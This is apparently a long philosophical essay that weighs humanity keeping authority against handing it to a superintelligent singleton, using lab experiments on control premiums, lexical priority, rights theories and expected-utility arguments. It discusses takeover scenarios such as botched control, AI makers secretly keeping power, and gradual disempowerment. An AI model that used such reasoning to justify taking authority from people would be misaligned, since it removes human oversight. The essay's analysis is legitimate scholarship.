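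However, the bot was very unlike a superintelligence. It always picked the agent's preferred project and set its effort at random, and participants knew this. The method accounts for the quality of the bot's decisions, since the principal can insist on a high enough effort. But it cannot show whether people would feel differently about a machine that understood their situation, explained its decisions and had a long record of being right.

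Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2016 that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly affect the result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites this as evidence that people want authorship of what happens. If a small effect is enough, many people might accept rule by an AI that let them adjust its decisions slightly, even though they would have given up final authority. A designer could exploit this by offering adjustments that made people feel involved but changed nothing important.

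Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019), in *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*, asked whether people reject interference only to affect the outcome, and report that 20% of their subjects rejected it. That share is much closer to the quarter of consistent participants who paid to bet on themselves in Owens and colleagues' experiment than to the 89% in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment. Estimates of how common the preference is depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

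### Deciding as a group

These participants decided alone, but humanity would have to keep its authority collectively. Buffat and colleagues compared their 60 individual principals with 30 two-person teams, whose members could chat online and had to agree on every choice. The teams' premium averaged 17.6%, almost the same as the individuals' 17.0%.

The average combined two very different groups, and the teams that had more trouble sharing control gave up more to keep it. In 21 teams, neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up during the decision-making. Their premium was only 8.6%, and in four of the ten games it was not significantly different from zero. In the other nine teams, at least one member reported such a problem, and the premium was 38.7%.

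Buffat and colleagues conclude that conflict distorts decisions, but nine teams is a small sample, and the researchers did not assign them to be in conflict. Stubbornness may instead lead people both to quarrel with their partners and to refuse to delegate. If conflict does raise the premium, a divided humanity might be most reluctant to hand over power when it was governing itself badly. We would then have to decide whether its reluctance showed how much it valued freedom or how badly it was making decisions.

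The individual experiments may also measure something that self-government does not provide. A voter among billions rarely carries out her own decision, so she would get little self-reliance from keeping humanity in charge. Democracy also does not protect her from interference as Neri and Rommeswinkel define it, because they count the influence of every other person's preferences on her life, including those of a majority that outvotes her. A premium for controlling one's own payoff can therefore justify a weight on personal freedom more easily than a weight on humanity's final authority.

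### From one euro to the whole future

The sums in these experiments are tiny. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment in France, 100 points were worth €2.50, so an average premium of about 40 points was worth about one euro. Applying such results to the future of humanity requires an assumption about how the premium changes with the stakes. A fixed sum would be negligible when billions of lives are at stake, but a fixed share of the stakes would matter as much as it does in the experiments.

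The evidence is mixed on whether this premium grows with the stakes. Bartling and colleagues found that it did. Neri and Rommeswinkel compared a model in which the dislike of interference is constant with one in which it is proportional to the money at stake. The two models fit about equally well when winning gave players a choice of cards. When winning only kept Player 2 out, the constant model fit best for about 55% of players and the proportional one for about 23%, but there were only 22 players in this group. All the stakes in their experiment were below nine euros, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about stakes billions of times larger.

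A percentage also depends on where the scale starts. In the game with a best effort of 40, keeping the decision was worth 116 points, so a premium of 17% would be about 20 points. But a principal got 100 points, less the cost of any effort, even if her project failed. Measured from that baseline, keeping the decision was worth only 16 points, and those 20 points would be a premium of more than 120%. Utilities have no natural zero, so we have to choose a baseline before we can turn "people give up 17% to stay in control" into a value of λ. Neri and Rommeswinkel's figure of 20% is easier to use because it is a share of the difference between a good outcome and a bad one, and that share stays the same when the zero point or the unit changes.

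The experiments also measure the value of one more decision to people who already make most of their own, and who went back to doing so after an hour or two. What a person would pay for one more glass of water is a poor guide to what she would pay to avoid having none. Similarly, losing all authority forever might be far worse than the sum of many small losses, which is a reason to think the laboratory premium understates λ. On the other hand, some of the premium may come from the enjoyment of playing a game oneself, which people could still have under a singleton.

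### The pull of the present arrangement

People often demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. This may partly explain the control premium in Bartling and colleagues' experiment, where the principal starts with the right to decide. It can't fully explain the premium, because Neri and Rommeswinkel's players had to buy the right to choose and still overbid. But it could have a large effect on what people say about handing over government to a superintelligence, since they live in a world that humans govern and may prefer it partly because they are used to it.

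In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected people to refuse to plug in, and took this to show that they care about more than how their lives feel. Similarly, people who refuse rule by a superintelligence that would govern well turn down a pleasant life for the sake of something else.

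In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could now return to their real lives. When he said nothing about those lives, 46% wanted to stay in the machine. When he said that they were really prisoners, 87% wanted to stay, and when he said that they were really rich artists in Monaco, half did. If people cared strongly about living in reality, a large majority would have chosen to leave in the first and last cases, but only about half did. De Brigard argued that many people prefer whatever life they already have, whether it is real or not.

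Dan Weijers objected in 2014 that the reversed version also has biases. For example, a person told to leave the machine would lose everyone she knows. When he asked instead about a stranger who was already familiar with both kinds of life, opinion was much more evenly divided than on Nozick's original question. So status quo bias seems to explain much of the resistance to the machine, though some people still preferred reality when Weijers tried to remove the bias.

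The same reversal applies to a handover. Suppose people had always lived under a competent singleton and it offered to step down, which would lower their welfare. Someone whose λ is really 20 should accept a loss of up to 20 points of welfare to gain authority, just as she should to keep it. If she would give up 20 points to keep human rule but only 5 to establish it, she values freedom itself at 5 points at most. The other 15 might reflect losses from switching systems, or a preference for what she is used to.

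### Whether the premium is a mistake

Even a perfect measurement of the premium would show only what people want, and people can want things that are bad for them. Buffat and colleagues treat the premium as a potential source of inefficiency. A manager who refuses to delegate to a better-informed colleague costs the firm's shareholders money, and they gain nothing from the manager's enjoyment of making decisions. Owens and colleagues are more cautious. They think losing money through mistaken beliefs clearly reduces welfare, but losing it to keep control may not, because the person may be getting something she values in return.

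Their distinction seems right for someone who bets her own money on her own quiz answer. She bears any loss and enjoys the control, so if she understood the odds, her choice doesn't seem to be an error. The distinction is less clear for a handover, because most of the people affected have not been born. If the present generation kept authority because it liked being in charge, and humanity died out as a result, later generations would lose their chance to live without ever having had that freedom. If it gave authority away because it cared little about control, later generations that cared more could not get it back. The present generation's control premium is therefore poor evidence of how much weight to give later generations' freedom.

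## When freedom may not be traded for welfare

The people in these experiments gave up a limited amount of money to keep control of a decision, so they put a price on control. But some philosophical views hold that no gain in welfare can make up for a loss of freedom, and others hold that freedom and welfare have no exact rate of exchange. No single finite λ in U = W + λF can represent these views, and most of them give up an axiom of expected utility theory.

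### Lexical priority

John Rawls defended the best-known view of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His first principle of justice gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, and his second covers opportunity and wealth. He gave liberty lexical priority, so no gain in wealth can make up for a loss of basic liberty. The term comes from dictionaries, where the second letters of two words affect their order only if the first letters are the same.

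Rawls gives liberty priority only when a society is well enough off for people to make real use of their liberties, and he permits a loss of liberty that protects liberty overall. A follower of Rawls might therefore accept a singleton that abolished the vote if this were the only way to save every other liberty.

Rawls wrote about the institutions of a society, not about gambles. Making λ infinite fails to extend his rule to gambles because, as Martin Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, an infinite value stays infinite when multiplied by any positive probability. With an infinite λ, a careful human government with a 90% chance of surviving in freedom would score the same as a reckless one with a 1% chance.

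Melvin Hausner developed a better method in 1954, which Nakamura describes as the first lexicographic extension of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Hausner gave up continuity and replaced the single utility number with a ranked list of numbers. The expected utility of a gamble is then also a list, and each entry is an ordinary probability-weighted average. We compare two gambles by their first entries and look at the second entries only if the first are equal.

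The first entry is freedom, with a value of 1 if people survive and are free and 0 otherwise, and the second is welfare. In the running example, Keep scores (0.9, 75) and Hand over scores (0, 81). Keep ranks higher, and would even if the 81 were 81 million. The careful government now also ranks above the reckless one, because 0.9 is greater than 0.01.

Even the smallest difference in the first entry, the chance of staying free, decides the ranking. Suppose one policy gives people a 0.900000001 chance of staying free with an average welfare of 1, and another gives them a 0.9 chance with an average welfare of 100. The first policy ranks higher because its chance of freedom is greater by one in a billion. Almost every large public decision changes that chance by at least as much, so welfare would hardly ever count. A government would have to close its hospitals if spending the money on AI security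 instead lowered the risk of a takeover by one in a billion.

Giving up continuity has this drawback under a singleton too. Free people with a welfare of 50 would refuse a plan that was almost certain to raise it to 100 if the plan carried a one-in-a-billion risk of well-run control. People living under well-run control would join a revolt that had a one-in-a-billion chance of success and would otherwise leave everyone under botched control.

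The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists two complaints about expected utility theory: it may struggle to accommodate absolute constraints, and it may give too much weight to tiny probabilities of enormous losses such as extinction. Giving freedom lexical priority over welfare addresses the first complaint but makes the second much worse.

### Ignoring small risks

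Defenders of lexical priority can answer that people may ignore a risk if it is small enough. Martin Smith gives the example of a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Many people think that no number of headaches outweighs a death, but they would still make the drive, which might kill someone. If the chance of a death is one in 100 million and we ignore any risk below one in 50 million, only the headache counts and the drive is permissible.

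However, the original problem returns just above the threshold. If we ignore only chances below one in a million, a two-in-a-million chance of freedom still counts, so it outweighs everything else. We would have to give up certain well-run control for that chance, even though botched control would be the almost certain result. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) reaches a similar result for theories that combine a superior good with a threshold: near-certain hell for any number of people can be better than near-certain heaven.

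A threshold also makes the verdict depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Martin Smith imagines a pile of painkillers that contains ten poison pills, each with a one-in-100-million chance of being the one you hand to your friend. If each poison pill counts as a separate outcome, all ten risks fall below the threshold and you may ignore them. If "the friend dies" is a single outcome, its probability is one in ten million, which is above the threshold, so you may not ignore it. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. This may work for pills and car journeys, but nobody knows what normal behaviour would be for a superintelligence in power.

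Small risks can also add up across decisions. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we are not sure whether he is acting on purpose. Suppose we may shoot if the probability that he is innocent is below some threshold. With two such skiers, each probability can be below the threshold while the probability that at least one is innocent is above it. We may then shoot either skier, but not both.

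The same thing can happen with human authority. Suppose people may adopt any AI system that has less than a 1% chance of ending human rule. Two systems with independent risks of 0.8% would each pass this test, but together they carry a risk of about 1.6%. If people adopted a hundred such systems, they would have about a 55% chance of losing authority, even though they followed the rule every time.

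Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that we owe constraints to individual people and not to groups of them. Each skier can complain only about the risk to himself, which is below the threshold, so we may shoot both. This reply depends on the risks falling on different people, but all hundred AI systems threaten the same people, each of whom can complain about the total risk. A limit on total risk would avoid the problem, but the first few systems would reach it, and people would have to refuse every later one, however useful.

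### Rights as constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of caring about rights. One is to count violations as bad outcomes and minimize them, which can justify violating one person's rights to protect several others. Nozick rejected this and treated rights as "side constraints" on what each of us may do. On his view, I may not violate your rights even to stop somebody else from committing more violations.

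Suppose a laboratory can impose a kind singleton on everyone today to prevent a worse one. If it does not, there is a 60% chance that a rival will impose a cruel singleton and a 40% chance that people will stay free. Someone who wants to minimize violations, and considers the cruel singleton ten times as bad as the kind one, would build the kind one, because its certain harm of 1 is less than the expected harm of 0.6 × 10 = 6 from not building it. Someone who accepts Nozick's constraint would refuse, because the laboratory would itself be violating people's rights.

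Lexical priority for human authority also favours refusing here, because refusing gives people a 40% chance of staying free and building gives them none. But if the kind singleton had a 50% chance of permanently returning power to people, lexical priority would favour building it, while Nozick's constraint would still forbid it.

Nozick left open whether one may break a constraint to avert a moral catastrophe. A handover raises this question because the alternative could be extinction. He also held that people can waive their own rights and, unlike Mill, thought a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery. So he would not have objected to people submitting themselves to an AI, but in his view a majority could not vote to submit the minority or later generations.

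A constraint of this kind rules out some options without ranking the rest, so a person can obey it and still maximize expected utility among the permitted options. It is harder to apply when an option only might violate someone's rights. Nozick asked how large the risk of a violation must be to count as a violation. Hardly anything is permissible if every risk counts, but counting only large risks requires a threshold again.

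### The liberal paradox

In 1970, Sen proved that respect for liberty can conflict with what everyone prefers. His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread.

If each man's preference decides whether he himself reads the book, nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. The social ranking therefore runs in a circle:

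prude reads ≻ lewd man reads ≻ nobody reads ≻ prude reads.

Two regions could have the same conflict over an AI that can govern only one of them. North distrusts the AI but would rather be governed by it than let it govern South. South wants North to try the AI, but would rather be governed by it than leave it unused. The paradox is a problem for any attempt to include liberty in a single social utility function. Harsanyi's sum of individual utilities always follows unanimous preferences, so in cases like these it has to overrule someone on a personal matter.

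Nozick answered that rights give each person control over certain features of the world, rather than ranking outcomes. Society can rank only the outcomes that remain after people have used that control. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed this idea in 1992 using game theory. In their account, a person's rights are the actions open to her, and the outcome depends on what everyone does.

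They support it with an example about shirts. A man wants to wear the same colour as his neighbour, but he has to choose before he knows what she will wear. He picks blue and she picks white. He would have preferred both of them to wear white, which differs from the actual outcome only in his own shirt. By Sen's definition, society has therefore failed to respect his liberty, even though he chose his shirt freely and nobody interfered.

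On this account Sen's circle disappears, because rights no longer generate a ranking, but the conflict with unanimous preference remains. If both men do as they like, the lewd man reads the book, although both would rather the prude read it. To get that outcome they would have to make a deal, and each must be free to refuse it.

Under this account, people facing a handover have the right to decide whether to keep authority, and anyone who imposes a singleton on them acts wrongly. The account includes no method for making that decision, so people still need some way to value the outcomes when they compare the free and controlled futures.

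### When neither future is better

A person may also find that there is no fixed rate at which they would trade freedom for welfare. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such cases hard choices. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) retells her best-known example, in which someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make her prefer law. It doesn't, so she does not consider the two careers equally good. Chang thinks such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

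A person who feels this way about Keep and Hand over violates completeness. In 1962, Robert Aumann showed that much of expected utility theory holds without this axiom. Some utility function still gives a higher expected utility to whichever option the person strictly prefers, but it also ranks pairs of options that she does not rank. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002) therefore represents her preferences with a set of utility functions. One gamble is at least as good as another for her exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

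Suppose her set contains every λ from 0 to 20. Hand over scores higher at λ = 0 and Keep scores higher at λ = 20, so she has no preference. Hand over would score higher at every λ in her set if the welfare of well-run control were above about 103, and Keep would if it were below about 83. Between these figures, raising that welfare by a few points usually still leaves her with no preference. If her values of λ only ran from 10 to 20, Keep would score higher at all of them in the original example, so a person can be vague about the value of freedom and still have a clear answer.

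Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) find in *Small amendment arguments* that rational choice can remain possible when a small improvement to one option fails to settle the choice. A person can still avoid any option that is worse than another available option, and if neither of two options is worse, she may take either.

What she should do is less clear when she is also uncertain about the results. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) raised this problem, and Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* retells it with two holidays, one in the Alps and one at the beach. You don't prefer either holiday to the other, and adding $20 to one would not make you prefer it. Vouchers for the two holidays are in two closed boxes, one larger than the other, and a fair coin determined which voucher went in which box. Somebody then adds $20 to the larger box. Should you take the larger box?

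Each box gives you an even chance of either holiday, and the larger box also gives you $20, so it seems that you should prefer the larger box. But however the coin landed, you would be comparing the Alps plus $20 with the beach, or the beach plus $20 with the Alps, and you do not prefer the larger box's contents in either case. Doody shows that these two arguments rest on principles that cannot all be true. If the boxes are equally good without the money, and adding $20 makes the larger box better than it was, then the larger box must be better than the smaller one. That contradicts the principle that you need not prefer an option when you know its result will not be better.

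Hare thinks you should take the money. Using a set of utility functions leads to the same choice, because the two options have equal expected utility on every function before the $20 is added to one of them. This reasoning helps with some decisions about AI. Suppose two policies each have a 50% chance of leading to human rule and a 50% chance of leading to a singleton, and each leads to human rule in the circumstances where the other leads to a singleton. If one policy also raises welfare slightly whatever happens, even someone who cannot compare human rule with a singleton should choose it. The reasoning does not help them choose between Keep and Hand over, because those options offer different chances of freedom.

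Agreement among all of a person's utility functions is not always convincing. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) considers the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. Suppose the person whose λ can be anything from 0 to 20 has to choose between shared rule and a coin toss. Shared rule has half the freedom of human rule and a welfare of 78. The toss leads to either human rule with a welfare of 72 or a singleton with a welfare of 86. On average, the toss gives her the same freedom as shared rule and one more point of welfare, so every function in her set favours it. Yet she prefers neither of its possible results to shared rule, so under the principle she should not prefer the toss.

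The paper proves that the principle is incompatible with independence when people have gaps of this kind in a rich enough set of preferences. Someone who gives up completeness because freedom and welfare are so different may therefore have to give up independence too, or accept gambles even though she could have declined every possible result without regret.

### Aversion to risk

Lara Buchak rejects independence for another reason. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person may care about how an option's possible results are spread out, and not only about their average. Her theory starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the value of a gamble is

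REU = u₁ + Σₖ r(P(at least uₖ)) × (uₖ − uₖ₋₁), summed from k = 2 to n.

With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives an uncertain improvement less weight than its probability. If r(p) = p², for example, a 60% chance of an improvement has a weight of only 0.36. The theory permits the choices people commonly make in Allais's example, which independence rules out.

In the running example, caution strengthens the case for Hand over, even though a handover is drastic. With r(p) = p² and welfare as utility, Keep scores 0.81 × 50 + 0.36 × 50 = 58.5 and Hand over scores 0.81 × 90 = 72.9, so Hand over's lead grows from 6 points to 14.4. Both options have the same 10% chance of disaster, so caution mainly affects the comparison between a mediocre human future and a flourishing one. The freedom weight needed to justify Keep rises from about 6.7 to about 17.8.

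The order is the same for every other cautious r. Hand over leads by 40r(0.9) − 50r(0.6). A cautious person's r is convex, so r(0.6) is at most two thirds of r(0.9) and the difference is never negative.

The answer can change if botched control is worse than extinction. Suppose botched control has a utility of −x. The table shows how large x has to be before Keep scores higher when freedom is given no weight.

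| Attitude to risk | Keep scores higher if x is above |
|---|---|
| r(p) = p (neutral) | 60 |
| r(p) = p² | 76 |
| r(p) = p⁵ | 48 |
| r(p) = p¹⁰ | 21 |

Caution alone is not a reason to refuse a handover, because its effect depends on how cautious a person is. A moderately cautious person will accept the risk of a worse botched singleton than a risk-neutral person will, because she also wants to avoid a mediocre human future. A very cautious person thinks about little except the worst case, so she prefers Keep as soon as a botched singleton is noticeably worse than extinction.

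People may also dislike not knowing the odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with known odds. Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this pattern also violates independence.

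People who dislike unknown odds have a reason to keep authority if they understand human government better than superintelligence. Suppose the chance of botched control could be anything up to 20%, and a person judges each option by the worst estimate she takes seriously. Hand over scores 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is less than Keep's 75. But if the risk of extinction under human rule could also be 20%, with the extra 10 percentage points taken from the chance of the mediocre future, Keep scores 70, which is less than Hand over's 72.

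### Money pumps

The main argument against giving up an axiom is that doing so leaves people open to exploitation. A series of trades can exploit someone with circular preferences, and Gustafsson argues that similar schemes, known as money pumps, work against people who violate the other axioms. Money pumps are meant to show that the preferences are irrational, so it does not matter that a permanent singleton would end further trades.

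Buchak's theory, with r(p) = p², illustrates his argument for independence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger never arrives, leaving people free with a utility of 100. If it does arrive, they can hand over authority for a guaranteed 65, or keep it with an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of 0. Once the danger arrives, handing over authority is worth 65 and keeping it is worth 0.64 × 100 = 64. But in advance, a plan to keep authority whatever happens is worth 0.81 × 100 = 81, while a plan to hand it over if the danger arrives is worth 65 + 0.25 × 35 = 73.75.

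Somebody offers these people a law that makes a handover impossible but takes 1 point from them. With the law they get 80. They foresee that without it they will hand over authority when the danger comes, which is worth 73.75 to them now. They accept the law, although they could have had 81 by rejecting it and keeping authority anyway.

Gustafsson's money pump for completeness uses four offers. Suppose a person cannot compare human rule with rule by a singleton, and adding a small fee does not make the two comparable.

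| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human rule, minus one fee | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Human rule, minus two fees | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | The singleton | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | The singleton, minus one fee | Human rule, with no fee |

She reasons backwards. At offer 4 she might choose either result, so declining offer 3 could leave her with the singleton minus a fee, and could not get her anything she prefers to the singleton. She would therefore accept offer 3. That means at offer 2 she would be choosing between human rule minus two fees and the singleton, and might again choose either. So declining offer 1 could cost her two fees, with no chance of anything better than human rule minus one fee. She therefore pays to accept offer 1, although she could have kept human rule for free by declining every offer.

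The scheme depends on her treating her own later choices as unpredictable. Critics reply that she can resolve never to choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down, and can then safely decline the early offers. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) adds that the well-known theorems do not themselves show that people who violate the axioms will be exploited. That conclusion needs further premises about how people choose over time.

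The people who bought the law could similarly resolve to stick to their original plan without the law. Gustafsson considers several versions of this reply and rejects them all. If they keep authority when they would now prefer to hand it over, he thinks they act irrationally. If making the plan changes what they prefer, they no longer have the preferences that caused the problem. If the plan makes it impossible to hand authority over, they had an extra option that was not in the example. And if they care about sticking to a plan for its own sake, he asks why a past decision should still matter once the reasons for it have gone.

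This last question has an answer in some cases. A people may value being able to bind itself and keep its word, as it does under a constitution, and many consider this part of self-government. But such people can count keeping to their own decision as part of the outcome, like the mother with her coin toss, and then they need not reject the independence axiom. This answer therefore supports treating freedom as a value within expected utility theory more than it supports Buchak's alternative.

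Gustafsson's case for the full independence axiom assumes completeness and transitivity, and his case for continuity assumes all the other axioms. Someone who can resist the four offers can therefore more easily resist much of what follows. But the money pump for a weaker form of independence, which the people who bought the law violate, does not assume completeness.

Gustafsson's only argument against lexical priority is what he calls almost a money pump. A person who always puts freedom before welfare would pay a fixed fee to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of losing it, and the same fee to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, and so on without limit. An exploiter could thus collect the fee in return for almost nothing. But the person still gets a small reduction in risk each time, and Gustafsson accepts that some preferences that violate continuity cannot lead to a sure loss. He also concedes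 that if one thing matters infinitely more than another, that may justify behaviour that otherwise looks fanatical. So lexical priority is harder to exploit than the other departures from expected utility theory, and the better reason to reject it is that it would require people to sacrifice almost all their welfare to remove a one-in-a-billion risk to their freedom.

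## Comparing free and controlled futures

Someone who gives freedom a finite weight λ can work out how large λ must be to justify refusing a handover. In the running example, Keep scores 75 + 0.9λ and Hand over scores 81, so the options tie when λ = 6/0.9, or about 6.7. If extinction also earns λ, because people were free until the end, Keep scores 75 + λ and the options tie when λ = 6.

A person can compare her own λ with these figures without using probabilities. She imagines well-run control with a welfare of 90 and asks herself the lowest welfare at which she would still prefer a free future. If she would accept 83 but not 80, her λ is between 7 and 10, and she should choose Keep.

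### Whether a failed humanity was free

The two break-even figures are close only because extinction is unlikely in the example. If flourishing and extinction were equally likely under Keep, its expected welfare would be 50, 31 points below Hand over's. Keep would then be better only if λ were above 62 when extinction gets no credit for freedom, or above 31 when it gets full credit. So the value of a free but failed future matters most when people are likely to fail, which is also when handing over is most tempting.

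The case for giving no credit is that people enjoy freedom over time, as they do health, and nobody enjoys anything after extinction. This view allows some credit if extinction comes late. If humanity governs itself for a third of the period in question and then dies out, that future gets a third of λ, and the break-even figure falls from 6.7 to 6.4. The same reasoning applies to welfare. The example gives extinction a welfare of 0, as if nobody lived after the choice. If people had a welfare of 50 during that third, this would add about 17 points of welfare to the failed future, and the break-even figure would fall to about 4.6. Botched control might also begin with some good years, which would raise the break-even figure again.

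The case for full credit is that freedom is a status. A person who never had a master was free, and her death does not change that. Perhaps the same is true of humanity. But on this view, someone with a λ of 100 would score guaranteed extinction at 100 and guaranteed well-run control at 90, so she would rather everyone died free than lived well under a ruler, which is hard to accept. If freedom is instead a good enjoyed over time, no λ leads to this conclusion, because an extinct humanity has no more freedom to enjoy.

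People admire those who chose death over slavery, but those people chose for themselves. Someone who refuses a handover on these grounds chooses for everybody, including children and people who would rather live. We also admire them partly for making the choice, and a humanity that died out by accident would not have made one. It therefore seems better to treat freedom as a good enjoyed over time. The calculations below do so and, for simplicity, ignore the years before a disaster.

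### How much the probabilities matter

In Owens and colleagues' experiment, participants bet on their own quiz answers and gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control. Applying these percentages to the controlled welfare of 90 gives a λ between 7.2 and 13.5. Keep then scores between 81.5 and 87.2, above Hand over's 81.

This result depends on using extinction as the baseline for the 90 points. If the baseline were instead the mediocre human future, which has a welfare of 50, the premium would apply to only 40 points, λ would be between 3.2 and 6, and Hand over would score higher. The experiment doesn't show which baseline is right.

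Small changes in the probabilities can also reverse the result. With a λ of 7.2, Hand over becomes the better option if half a percentage point of probability moves from flourishing to extinction, or if the chance of botched control falls from 10% to 9.4%. With a λ of 13.5, the same shift would have to be about 5.5 percentage points, or the chance of botched control would have to fall to about 3%.

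The following table shows how large λ has to be for Keep to score higher. The chance of a mediocre human future stays at 30%, so any extra risk of extinction lowers the chance of flourishing by the same amount.

| Chance of extinction under Keep | Botched control 5% | Botched control 10% | Botched control 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 11.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 20% | 25.6 | 20 | 8.8 |

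Halving or doubling the two risks moves the break-even figure anywhere from 0, where Keep scores higher on welfare alone, to about 26. That range is much wider than the one the laboratory premium gives for λ, and nobody knows either risk to within a factor of two. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that people in San Francisco's AI circles discuss the probability of extinction constantly, and that many put it at 10% or higher. Two of these people could easily make opposite choices even if both had a λ of 10. Better evidence about an AI ruler's reliability could therefore do more to settle the question than a better measure of freedom.

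### The freedom of later generations

Extinction, like a handover, ends human self-government, and extinction cannot be reversed. Someone who values long-run freedom should therefore compare how likely people are to end up free under each option. Let h be the chance that a competent singleton eventually gives authority back for good. People end up free with probability 0.9h if they hand over authority, and with probability 1 − q if they keep it and face an extinction risk of q. When q is 10%, handing over cannot make freedom more likely than keeping authority does. When q is 50%, handing over makes freedom more likely if h is above about 56%, and a large λ then becomes a reason to hand over.

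h may be low even if the singleton is willing to leave. A reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argued that keeping human institutions in place would probably not be enough. The institutions could formally survive while the people in them lost the competence to take back control, especially if those people only advised and reviewed proposals and never did the work from start to finish.

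The result can also depend on how long the future lasts. Suppose it lasts ten generations and the same outcome applies to all of them. Hand over's lead in welfare grows from 6 points to 60. If each generation's freedom is worth λ, Keep's gain also grows tenfold, and the break-even figure remains 6.7 per generation. But if humanity's independence is worth λ only once, the break-even figure rises to about 67, and it keeps rising as the future gets longer. So if someone values freedom as a status of the whole species, it may hardly affect the result in a long enough future.

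These calculations count the absence of future people as a loss. Some philosophers deny that never existing is bad for anyone. If they are right, the only loss from extinction is the welfare and freedom of people alive at the time, and a risk of extinction is a weaker reason to hand control to a superintelligence.

### Human tyrants

A future counts as free here if humans hold final authority, even if those humans are only a dictator and his friends. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks AI might create great abundance and unprecedented freedom, but explores a less likely case in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Most people would then be no freer than they would be under a ruling superintelligence.

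Suppose all the mediocre futures in the running example are tyrannies. Only the flourishing futures then receive λ, so Keep scores 75 + 0.6λ and the break-even value of λ rises from 6.7 to 10. If the tyranny also lowers welfare from 50 to 20, Keep scores 66 + 0.6λ, and λ must exceed 25 for Keep to be the better choice. Much of the case for keeping authority therefore depends on the assumption that people would share that authority.

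Human tyrants have so far been mortal and have depended on other people to work, fight and administer. A singleton would have neither weakness. AI could also end this dependence for human tyrants, since a dictator with AI workers, officials and soldiers would need almost nobody else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive.

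Handing authority to an AI does not reliably avoid this danger, because somebody has to build the AI and choose its goals. If its makers secretly keep the power to instruct it, people who thought they were choosing rule by a singleton have chosen rule by a small group of humans. In the example, the probability of botched control should include this possibility.

### Delaying or not building

Keep combines two policies. People could build a superintelligence and try to stay in charge of it, or they could decide not to build one, at least for now. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the first policy would fail. He believes that every alternative to a handover he has seen either involves something worse or is too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI.

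We can add a pause on building superintelligence as a third option, using invented numbers. Suppose the pause gives people a free future with a welfare of 80 if it holds. With probability p it breaks down, someone builds a superintelligence in haste, and the result is as bad as extinction. The pause scores (1 − p)(80 + λ). For a person whose λ is 10, Keep scores 84, Hand over scores 81 and the pause scores 90(1 − p). The pause is her best option if p is below about 6.7%, and her worst if p is above 10%. For someone who gives freedom no weight, even a pause that was certain to hold would score 80, one point less than Hand over.

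Much of the argument about pauses in late 2026 concerned p and who could lower it. The writer Scott Alexander opposed a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which people at AI companies stop work and warn the public. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says he still supported advocacy for a global pause. But he also wanted to leave room for a "plan C", in which the more responsible companies go as fast as they can, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on Vitalik Buterin's website, describes and criticizes this plan.

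The essay objects that plan C amounts to an openly domineering plan to win the race, because in both cases a group that considers itself good builds the dangerous technology first. In the example, plan C lowers the risk of botched control only if the group really is careful, and it may raise the risk of human tyranny.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a more limited pause, in which one company stops training more capable models and moves its staff to safety research and products, but resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. This would help the company learn about p. If rivals follow, a wider pause looks more likely to hold. If they don't, the company has lost some time but keeps competing. The value of this information is similar in form to the quasi-option value of delaying an irreversible decision.

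### Being unsure how much freedom matters

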